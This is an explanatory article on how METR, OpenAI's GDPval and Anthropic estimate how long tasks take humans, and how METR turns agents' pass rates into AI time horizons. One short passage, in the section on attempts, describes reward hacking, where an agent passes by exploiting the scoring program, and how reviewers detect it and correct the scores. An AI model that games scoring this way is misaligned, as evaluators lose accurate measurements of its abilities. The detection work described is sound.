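For GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected completion times from the professionals who created the tasks. They had an average of 14 years' experience and based the tasks on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal document. When the professionals submitted a task, they also stated how long it takes in real life. Several reviewers from the same occupation then checked these times and corrected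 errors.

In GDPval, experienced professionals report how long they took on the kind of work they usually do, so their times should be shorter than a newcomer's. Collecting the times takes almost no extra effort, since it adds one question to a form the professionals are already filling in. Reviewers can catch a figure that looks wrong, but they didn't see the work being done, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have overstated or understated their times.

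For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the average completion time was 404 minutes, or about 6.7 hours. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 5 hours and a range from half an hour to 100 hours. The higher average may come from the expert reviewers, who estimated how long each task would take as part of their ratings.

OpenAI did log the time that people spent checking the AI systems' work. Its software recorded the graders' times, which averaged 109 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues combined the two kinds of time to work out whether AI saves labour. In one scenario, a professional asks a model to do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole job themselves if the result isn't good enough:

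expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − model's win rate) × human time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to the professional's 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is 44 minutes less than the 404 minutes the job takes without AI, so the professional works about 1.12 times as fast.

That result depends heavily on the average of 404 minutes that professionals reported. If the true average were 291 minutes, GPT-5 would save no time, and if it were lower, GPT-5 would slow people down. A true average of 291 minutes would mean the professionals overstated their times by about 40%, which is possible when people recall them from memory.

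### Estimates by language models

The cheapest method is to have a language model estimate how long a person would take, which also works for tasks that no benchmark covers. In November 2025, Anthropic used its language model Claude to analyse 100,000 conversations from its chat service. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a human professional would need for the task without AI, and how long the task took with AI.

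For example, if someone got help with a tenancy agreement, Claude would read the conversation and estimate how long a professional would have needed to write the agreement alone. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reports that Claude estimated the typical task at about 90 minutes of human work, and that people finished it roughly 80% faster with Claude. Anthropic also compared these estimates with both human estimates and recorded working times on a set of software tasks, and called Claude's accuracy promising.

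*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) uses the same definitions to study coding agents. It defines the time savings factor as the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with AI. A job that would take two hours without AI and half an hour with an agent has a factor of 4. METR calculated the factor for each person on each day.

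In coding transcripts, unlike in ordinary chats, an agent can start other agents and send them instructions that can look just like messages a person typed. METR checked 100 messages labeled as human from its most advanced user and found none that were obviously mislabeled.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes a later Anthropic report that measured more than time savings. Claude read anonymised transcripts and estimated, among other things, how long a person would need for each task without AI, the level of education involved, and whether the task succeeded. Among requests made through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies build Claude into their software, about 60% of tasks estimated to take a person under an hour succeeded, compared with about 45% of those over five hours. The success rate fell to 50% at an estimated 3.5 hours.

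This Anthropic figure looks like one of METR's time horizons, but Claude supplied both the human time and the judgment of whether the task succeeded. METR gets most of its times from people and uses a scoring program to determine whether an AI agent has passed. Anthropic's figure also covers only tasks that customers chose to give Claude.

Language models can also label benchmark tasks. Oliva and colleagues built SPICE, which uses one to produce the same kinds of labels that OpenAI's developers gave, including effort estimates. They estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks costs $5.10 with SPICE and about $100,000 with human experts. They tested the tool's judgments of clarity and test quality, but not its effort estimates.

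### Comparing the methods

The costs below use the $143.61 hourly rate where the method involves timed professionals.

| Method | Who supplies the time | For which worker | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed attempts (HCAST) | Contractors working against the clock | A skilled person new to the task | About 4.5 hours, or $650, per attempt | Few people attempt each task, and those who give up drop out of the average |
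| Timing app (SWAA) | The evaluator's own staff | A skilled person who already knows the instructions | Seconds per attempt, plus building the app | The times leave out overhead that longer tasks include |
| Fixed budget (RE-Bench) | The evaluator, who sets eight hours in advance | A skilled person who may use AI tools | 8 hours, or about $1,150, per attempt | Tasks of unequal difficulty get the same time |
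| Annotators' brackets (SWE-bench Verified) | Developers who have read the solution | An experienced engineer with a few hours in the codebase | Under half an hour per developer per task, including other labels | Hindsight makes the problem look quicker to solve |
| Self-reports (GDPval) | The professional who built the task | An expert doing familiar work | One question on a form, plus review | People misjudge or misremember their own hours |
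| Language model estimates (Anthropic) | Claude, from a transcript | An imagined professional without AI | About half a cent per task, going by SPICE | Nobody does the task, and the model can't see work that happened outside the conversation |

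## How is an AI system's time horizon calculated?

Once each task has a human time, METR determines which tasks an AI system completes. It then turns that record into one number using a formula with two unknowns, which it works out separately for each system.

### From attempts to passes and fails

A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The simplest scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used runs one command at a time until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. They used a more elaborate one for o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that seemed to struggle with tools. At each step, this scaffold has the model propose six commands and score them, then runs the highest-scoring one. METR's engineers adjust the scaffold on separate practice tasks to avoid tailoring it to the tasks used to measure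 the time horizon.

Each agent originally attempted each of the 170 tasks about eight times, since it can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. METR now makes six attempts per task. GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text to use the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, reasoning that the much more capable GPT-3 had failed them all.

Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and people check them and correct the scores.

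Every attempt then becomes a pass or a fail, depending on whether it reaches the baseliners' target score on an HCAST task or the average human score on a RE-Bench task. This discards some information, because an agent that gets most of the way to the target fails just like one that does nothing. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from about one hour to nearly two. They kept pass/fail scoring because, on most tasks, averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than doing human-level work half the time.

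Some tasks are also closely related. HCAST, for example, has a family of tasks in which the agent builds crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can build one can probably build the others, so they shouldn't count as fully separate pieces of evidence. METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as 16 tasks and counting it as one. METR (2026) found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

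### The formula

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success depends on the task's human time as follows:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon. If the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function 1/(1 + e^−x) is called the logistic sigmoid because its graph is shaped like a flattened S.

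The same formula is easier to work with as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86 has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task. The task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are 4^0.86, or about 3.3 to 1. A 4-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the odds are about 1 to 3.3, which is a 23% chance.

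| Human time | Horizon ÷ human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 33.8 | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1/2 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 4 hours | 1/4 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 1/8 | 0.17 | 14% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/0.86), or about 5, where 0.86 is the curve's slope. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes. With a steeper slope of 1.5 and the same 50% horizon, it would be about 24 minutes.

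### Finding the two unknowns

METR picks the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each task, the calculation compares the agent's pass rate, S, with the chance the formula predicts, P:

weight × (S × ln P + (1 − S) × ln(1 − P))

The computer adds this up over all the tasks and searches for the horizon h and slope β that give the highest total. Suppose an agent passes a 15-minute task on 6 of its 8 attempts, so S is 0.75. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, the formula predicts 77% and the task contributes −0.56. With a horizon of 20 minutes and the same slope, it predicts 56% and the task contributes −0.64, which is lower, so this task is evidence for the longer horizon.

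This scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the formula predicts a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task and the agent passes only 90% of the time, the task contributes −0.69, about twice the penalty for correctly predicting 90%. The computer can avoid that penalty by fitting a flatter curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks. But the curve has only two unknowns, so flattening it for short tasks also flattens it for long ones. That usually raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

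METR showed how large this effect can be by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, so that the agent passed every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Failing a few trivial tasks can therefore lengthen an agent's 50% horizon. METR has tried other curve shapes, which reduce this problem to different degrees.

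### How this differs from item response theory

The usual exam version of item response theory adds a slope to the simple formula for ability and difficulty, and gives each question its own slope:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−slope(ability − difficulty))

METR's formula has the same form, with ln h as the agent's ability and ln t in place of an estimated difficulty, but METR fits a slope for each agent instead of each task. For the 16 agents and 170 tasks in the 2025 paper, the exam version would estimate 356 numbers: 16 abilities, 170 difficulties and 170 slopes. METR's version estimates 32, an ability and a slope for each agent.

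Because human completion time sets each task's difficulty, METR can fit each agent separately, and adding a system to its chart doesn't change the other systems' horizons. But with this method, METR gives up some of the tools that testers use to design efficient tests, such as measures of how much they learn about a person from each question.

The disadvantage appears when human completion time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI systems. If a task takes people ten minutes and every AI system fails it, item response theory rates it as hard. METR's formula still counts it as a ten-minute task, so the failures lower every agent's horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare systems across many benchmarks, uses item response theory instead. As Nguyen and Fithian note, it doesn't tie ability to an outside unit. That lets it combine benchmarks, but its scores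 are harder to interpret than a number of hours.

If each agent has its own slope, two agents' curves can cross. An agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 6 minutes. One with a 45-minute horizon and a slope of 1.2 has an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes, so the ranking depends on the success rate you choose. METR found that a single slope for all agents predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes do, and so did Nguyen and Fithian.

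### How precise is a horizon?

METR could have written a different 170 tasks, and the horizons would have come out differently. Kwa and colleagues estimate how differently with a bootstrap, which creates new versions of a dataset by drawing repeatedly from the original. Theirs has three levels:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the original suite. The same family can come up more than once, and others will be missing.
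2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each task drawn, draw attempts in the same way from those the agent made.

They then recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

Suppose a suite has a crossword family with two tasks, a debugging family with three, and a web search family with one. Drawing three families with replacement might produce crosswords once, debugging twice and web search not at all. The two tasks then drawn from the crossword family might be the same puzzle. Families are drawn first because an AI system tends to succeed or fail on related tasks together. Drawing tasks individually would treat the three debugging tasks as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow.

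The intervals are wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 post on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals had typically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but had widened as the best systems failed fewer of the tasks.

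Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Rerunning the same agent on the same tasks would change the result much less than the interval suggests. The errors are also similar across systems, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every system's horizon. This makes comparisons between systems somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, though the author still saw little point in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

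The bootstrap treats each human time as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14% and the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

### The 2025 results

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, 39 minutes for o1, and about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-2's figure comes entirely from the SWAA questions that take people seconds, 40% of which it answered correctly. Some of these questions are multiple-choice, and METR's formula doesn't account for guessing. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3.

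The trend comes from plotting the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with an uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days). Going from 2 seconds to 110 minutes takes just under 12 doublings. o3 was above the line, which might have meant that progress had sped up since 2024, but there were too few systems to tell.

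The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so o3's would have been between 18 and 28 minutes. They doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope. A slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon four times shorter, and a slope of 0.77 makes it six times shorter. The similar doubling times mean that the slopes did not change much as the systems improved.

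Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon, and the doubling time also matters more for forecasts. In their example, which starts from o1's 39 minutes and assumes a doubling every 218 days, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

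### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR published new estimates called Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing platform to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before.

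| System | Old horizon in minutes (95% interval) | New horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
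| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The old estimate for o3 in this table is 94 minutes, although the 2025 paper gave about 110, so METR's figures for the same system have changed even without a new task suite.

The new platform explains little of the change. When METR ran the old tasks on both platforms, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on one and 270 minutes on the other. METR attributes most of the change to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

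The new estimates generally fall inside the old intervals, as METR points out, but the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell to 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The intervals describe how much the estimates could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The new suite kept 155 of the old tasks, 102 of them unchanged, so the estimates should have moved less than the intervals allow.

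The older systems' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made progress look faster. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 21 months later, the horizon doubled four times on the old suite and almost six times on the new one. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for systems released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR hadn't tested the three earliest systems on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons.

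METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite better overall. A forecaster relying on the trend since 2023 would still have seen the estimated doubling time drop by a fifth, though no AI system had changed.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had maximised 10 times the likelihood total minus β², which favoured flatter curves, instead of finding the most probable values of h and β. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a formula from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull every slope towards zero.

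A flatter curve raises a strong system's time horizon and lowers a weak system's. If a strong system passes 80% of one-hour tasks and the slope is 0.86, its 50% horizon is 5 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.80 and the pass rate on one-hour tasks stays the same, the horizon becomes 5.7 hours, although the system hasn't passed any more tasks. The same change lowers the horizon of a weak system that passes 20% of one-hour tasks from 12 minutes to 10.6.

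Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older systems' less. It generally raised the 80% horizons. The January figures in the table above predate this correction. Kwa and colleagues had tested different penalty strengths in 2025 and found that they barely changed the long-run trend. But horizons grew by a factor of thousands over that trend, so its slope could stay nearly the same even if the penalty noticeably changed individual horizons near the length of the suite's longest tasks.

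A handful of tasks can change the estimates there more than the mistake did. About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench tasks that the system had done very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR attributed the drop to the small number of tasks.

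Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with new evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Common misreadings

The only time used to calculate an AI system's time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks, though some mistake the horizon for how long the system can work on its own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, which says people often misinterpret METR's plot because the measure is complex.

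A system may often fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon, though some people think it can do them all reliably. The agent in the worked example has a one-hour horizon but fails almost a quarter of 15-minute tasks. Some jobs, especially those where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, are worth giving to an AI system only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Even near a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when its estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking GPT-5 to retry a two-hour task it has just failed may therefore not help.

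The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds for the agent in the worked example, but this isn't a reliable guide to what length of task is safe to delegate. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

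Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can delegate to it. Even if a system with twice the horizon needs help half as often, METR expects its failures to be more complicated, so each one takes a person longer to fix.

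## How noisy and how biased are the times?

METR's formula treats each task's human time as exact, but recorded times can be both noisy and biased. They are noisy because people differ, so a second group of baseliners would have produced a different number. The way METR collects the times can also bias them all in one direction. Timing more people in the same way would reduce the noise but not the bias.

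### How far apart are two attempts at the same task?

Kwa and colleagues found that baseline times are roughly lognormal, like test-takers' response times. In March 2026, METR measured the spread of these times by comparing successful attempts at the same task, taking their geometric mean as the task's true length. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of that length, which for a one-hour task means between 20 minutes and 3 hours.

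That is a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms. Averaging several attempts divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of attempts. METR typically has about four attempts per task, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and if all four succeed, the standard deviation falls to 0.39. For the one-hour task, 80% of such averages would then be between about 36 and 99 minutes. Many tasks have fewer than four successes.

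METR's figures are consistent with one another. If times are lognormal with this spread and each task has four attempts, the ordinary average should exceed the geometric mean by about 26%. One of the METR paper's main authors put the difference at about 25%.

An expert's estimate of how long a task takes is slightly noisier than one person's measured time. For some METR tasks, a researcher estimated the length before anyone attempted them under timed conditions. About 80% of those estimates fell within a factor of four of the measured time, with a standard deviation of 1.05, though part of the gap is noise in the measured times. In METR's current suite, 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate.

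Kwa and colleagues tested whether noise in the baseline times matters for their forecast. They multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of baseline times, refitted everything, and noted when the trend would reach a one-month horizon. The date barely moved across 10,000 repetitions, because errors in 170 tasks largely cancel and are small compared with the range of task lengths. But the random factors were as likely to raise a time as to lower it, so this test cannot detect a method that makes long tasks look short or short ones look long.

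### Leaving out the people who failed

METR bases its times for HCAST tasks on only the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. The people who finish are disproportionately the fast ones, so the average time is too short, and this bias is largest on the tasks with the most failures.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme example in which one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every length equally likely, and another takes them anywhere from 1 to 100. Because METR effectively capped attempts at eight hours, the successful attempts at both tasks would be spread evenly between one and eight hours. The two tasks would get about the same rating, although one typically takes nine times as long as the other.

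Statisticians call a missing finishing time censored and have methods for taking it into account. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two others give up after 5. METR's rating would be the geometric mean of the first three times, about 2.9 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 5 hours each, the geometric mean of all five is at least about 3.6 hours.

METR chose not to do this because it doubted that the failures were good evidence about the tasks. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps out of boredom, or moved on to a task with better expected pay. When an engineer quits a task after two hours because another pays better, this is weaker evidence that the task takes longer than two hours than if they had worked hard on it for that long without finishing. Still, Kwa and colleagues expect their ratings for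 long tasks to be too low, which would lead them to underestimate both the horizons and how fast those horizons are growing.

The baseliners' own time horizon shows how many attempts this affects. Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the human attempts, just as they do for AI systems, and got a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight. By that standard GPT-5, with a horizon of over two hours, had overtaken skilled professionals by August 2025. METR regards the human figure as artificially low because of the incentives. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using it anyway, because the required success rate for AI systems stays at 50% however long the task, while people's success rate falls. Both positions depend on how many of the people who gave up would have finished if giving up had carried a penalty, and nobody has tested this.

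### The cost of being new

Other biases make tasks look longer than they are. In METR's recordings of baselines, instructions and submission took up to 75% of the time on short tasks. Five minutes of reading instructions doubles the length of a five-minute task but adds about 1% to an eight-hour one. People in the recordings also spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding.

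Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's internal issues, but the individual times look more like a fixed amount of extra time per issue than a constant multiplier.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| 11: write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |
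| 8: change how a bootstrap weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |

The ratio varies by a factor of three, while the extra time stays between about 60 and 95 minutes. That is roughly what you'd expect if newcomers need an hour or so to learn the code before making any change. Four issues are too few to show whether the extra time is fixed or proportional to the length of the task, but the difference matters. If newcomers took ten times as long on everything, every horizon would be ten times too long by a maintainer's standard and the doubling time would stay the same, whereas a fixed delay would mostly inflate the times for short tasks.

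The contractors and the AI systems had different difficulties. Contractors asked what a tool was, or had to look up a statistical method. The models didn't need the tools explained, but had trouble finding their way around the larger codebase. On issue 11, which a maintainer could finish in under five minutes, they failed in about 30 of 30 attempts. METR now states on its measurements page that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

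### Why SWE-bench Verified gave a 70-day doubling time

When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for systems released in 2024. They think the time labels partly explain the difference. OpenAI's annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the codebase, so their estimates left out the time a newcomer would need to learn it.

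To check these times, METR had contractors attempt six of the tasks. Four were labelled "under 15 minutes", which METR had converted to 3.9 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The other two were labelled "1 to 4 hours", which METR had converted to 2 hours, and each took between 2 and 3 hours. METR's converted times were therefore about eight times too short for the easy tasks and about right for the hard ones.

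This exaggerates the gap between the easy and hard brackets, which appears to run from 3.9 minutes to 2 hours, or about five doublings. By the contractors' times, it runs from 33 minutes to a little over 2 hours, which is two doublings. An AI system that moved from the easy bracket to the hard one in a year would seem to have improved two and a half times as fast as it actually had.

The horizons have the same pattern. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024, had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. o1, released that December, had horizons of 51 minutes and 39 minutes. The weaker system's horizon was nearly eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while the stronger system's was slightly longer. Dividing out the stretch would turn 70 days into something like 170, more than enough to explain the gap, but a correction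 based on six tasks could easily be wrong by a large factor. AI developers' training on some of the solutions may also have made progress look faster.

### Estimates against the clock

Software engineering researchers have compared estimated and actual working times for decades, because companies use the estimates to set budgets and deadlines. *A review of surveys on software effort estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that most projects overran their estimates, by 30 to 40% on average.

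Estimators also give different estimates for the same task at different times. For *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort* (2007), Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced professionals to estimate the effort for 60 tasks over three months. Six of the tasks came up twice. The same person's two estimates for a task differed by 71% on average, with a correlation of 0.7. A company can allow for overruns, which are a bias, by adding a third to every budget, but it can't allow for inconsistency this way.

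It is hard to tell whether METR's estimates are too long or too short. If engineers underestimate how long projects take, the estimates for long tasks will be too short. The HCAST contributor worried that estimates were too long. Nobody had completed his task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours his own tester reported, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. He trusted his tester, but METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Still, the trend hardly changed when he dropped every estimated task from the 2025 data. He tentatively suggested that no AI system had solved most of these tasks because they were so difficult, and that their exact lengths therefore had little effect on the curves. If so, the lengths will matter more once systems start to solve the tasks.

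People can misjudge how long work took even after doing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well. Each issue was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

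Those tools are out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what AI does for developers now. But the developers' error in judgment still matters for human completion times. They could see a clock, but they misjudged how their time compared with doing the same issue without AI, which they hadn't done. GDPval's professionals have an easier estimate to make, since they have done the work they are timing. An annotator who has never attempted a task, or a language model reading a transcript, has to estimate the time for the whole job without that experience.

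Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates on software tasks that the developers had also estimated in advance. The developers' estimates ranked the tasks only moderately well, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.5 with the logged times. Claude did slightly worse, though it had much less information about the projects. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so its estimates covered a narrower range than the real times.

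### What timing error does to a horizon

Random errors make a horizon less certain and also bias it up or down, by an amount one can calculate.

Write each recorded time as the true time multiplied by a random error, which in logarithms becomes a sum:

ln(recorded time) = ln(true time) + error

We assume that the errors in log time average zero, are as large for short tasks as for long ones, and are unrelated to the true time or to how hard the task is for AI. We also assume that the true log times are normally distributed, with a centre that corresponds to the suite's geometric mean time. For this example, we take error to make up 20% of the variance in recorded log time and real differences between tasks to make up the other 80%.

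A very long recorded time is probably an overestimate. The best guess at the task's true time is therefore closer to the centre, at 80% of the recorded distance on a log scale. If the centre is 30 minutes and the recorded time is 4 hours, or 8 times the centre, the best guess is 8^0.8, or about 5.3 times the centre, which is about 2 hours 40 minutes.

An AI system's success depends on the true time. Putting the best guess into METR's formula, with c for the log of the centre, gives:

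ln(odds of success) = β × [ln h − c − 0.8 × (ln(recorded time) − c)]

The odds now respond to the recorded time with a slope of 0.8β, so the fitted curve is a fifth less steep than the true one. The odds are even when the recorded distance from the centre is the true distance divided by 0.8. A system whose true horizon is 4 times the centre will therefore seem to have a horizon 4^(1/0.8), or about 5.7, times the centre. In the example, a true horizon of 2 hours appears to be 2 hours 50 minutes.

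| True horizon, as a multiple of the centre | Horizon from the recorded times |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 32 |

Error in the times raises the estimated horizons of strong systems and lowers those of weak ones, but does not change the estimate for a system whose horizon is in the middle of the range of task times. It also makes progress look faster, because the gaps between horizons on the log scale grow by a quarter. A horizon that really doubles every 200 days would seem to double every 160.

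The 80% horizon can move the other way. With a true slope of 0.86, the system with the 2-hour horizon has a true 80% horizon of 24 minutes. This is below the centre, so error lowers it to about 23 minutes. The real drop would be somewhat larger because the true times scatter around the best guess, which flattens the curve a little more without moving the 50% horizon.

METR's figures for the noise suggest that error makes up much less than 20% of the variance across its whole suite. If the tasks are spread evenly on the log scale from one second to 30 hours, the share is about 3%, and a horizon 4 times the suite's centre would be measured as 4.2 times. The share would be about 24% for a suite that starts at one minute and relies entirely on researchers' estimates of the times. The newest systems are closer to the second case, because they pass nearly all the short tasks, so their horizons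 depend on the long ones, most of which METR has never timed.

METR tried to measure the effect directly with a method called SIMEX. It added more random noise to the recorded times, refitted the curves, and tracked how the horizons changed, then extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no noise. This correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. It barely changed the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5. The directions match the derivation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

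The result assumes that errors are unrelated to the true times. Claude's estimates of software tasks don't meet this assumption, because they are too low for long tasks and too high for short ones. If an estimator records every task at 80% of its true log distance from the centre, a horizon of 4 times the centre is measured as 4^0.8, or about 3, times the centre. Timing tasks with a language model could therefore make strong systems look weaker than they are, while noisy human estimates make them look stronger.

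### Witkin's case against the baseliners

The harshest published criticism of METR's human times is the writer Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in the AI publication Transformer. The HCAST team recruited its 140 baseliners mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and each attempted about four tasks. Witkin calculated that this left around three successful times per task, from a small circle of people, many of whom appear several times in the data. He considers it unscientific to present these results as the time a task takes "humans".

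Witkin also objected to the pay. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. Those who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task, and the fastest got a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argued that only one person could win the speed bonus, so most people still earned more by working slowly.

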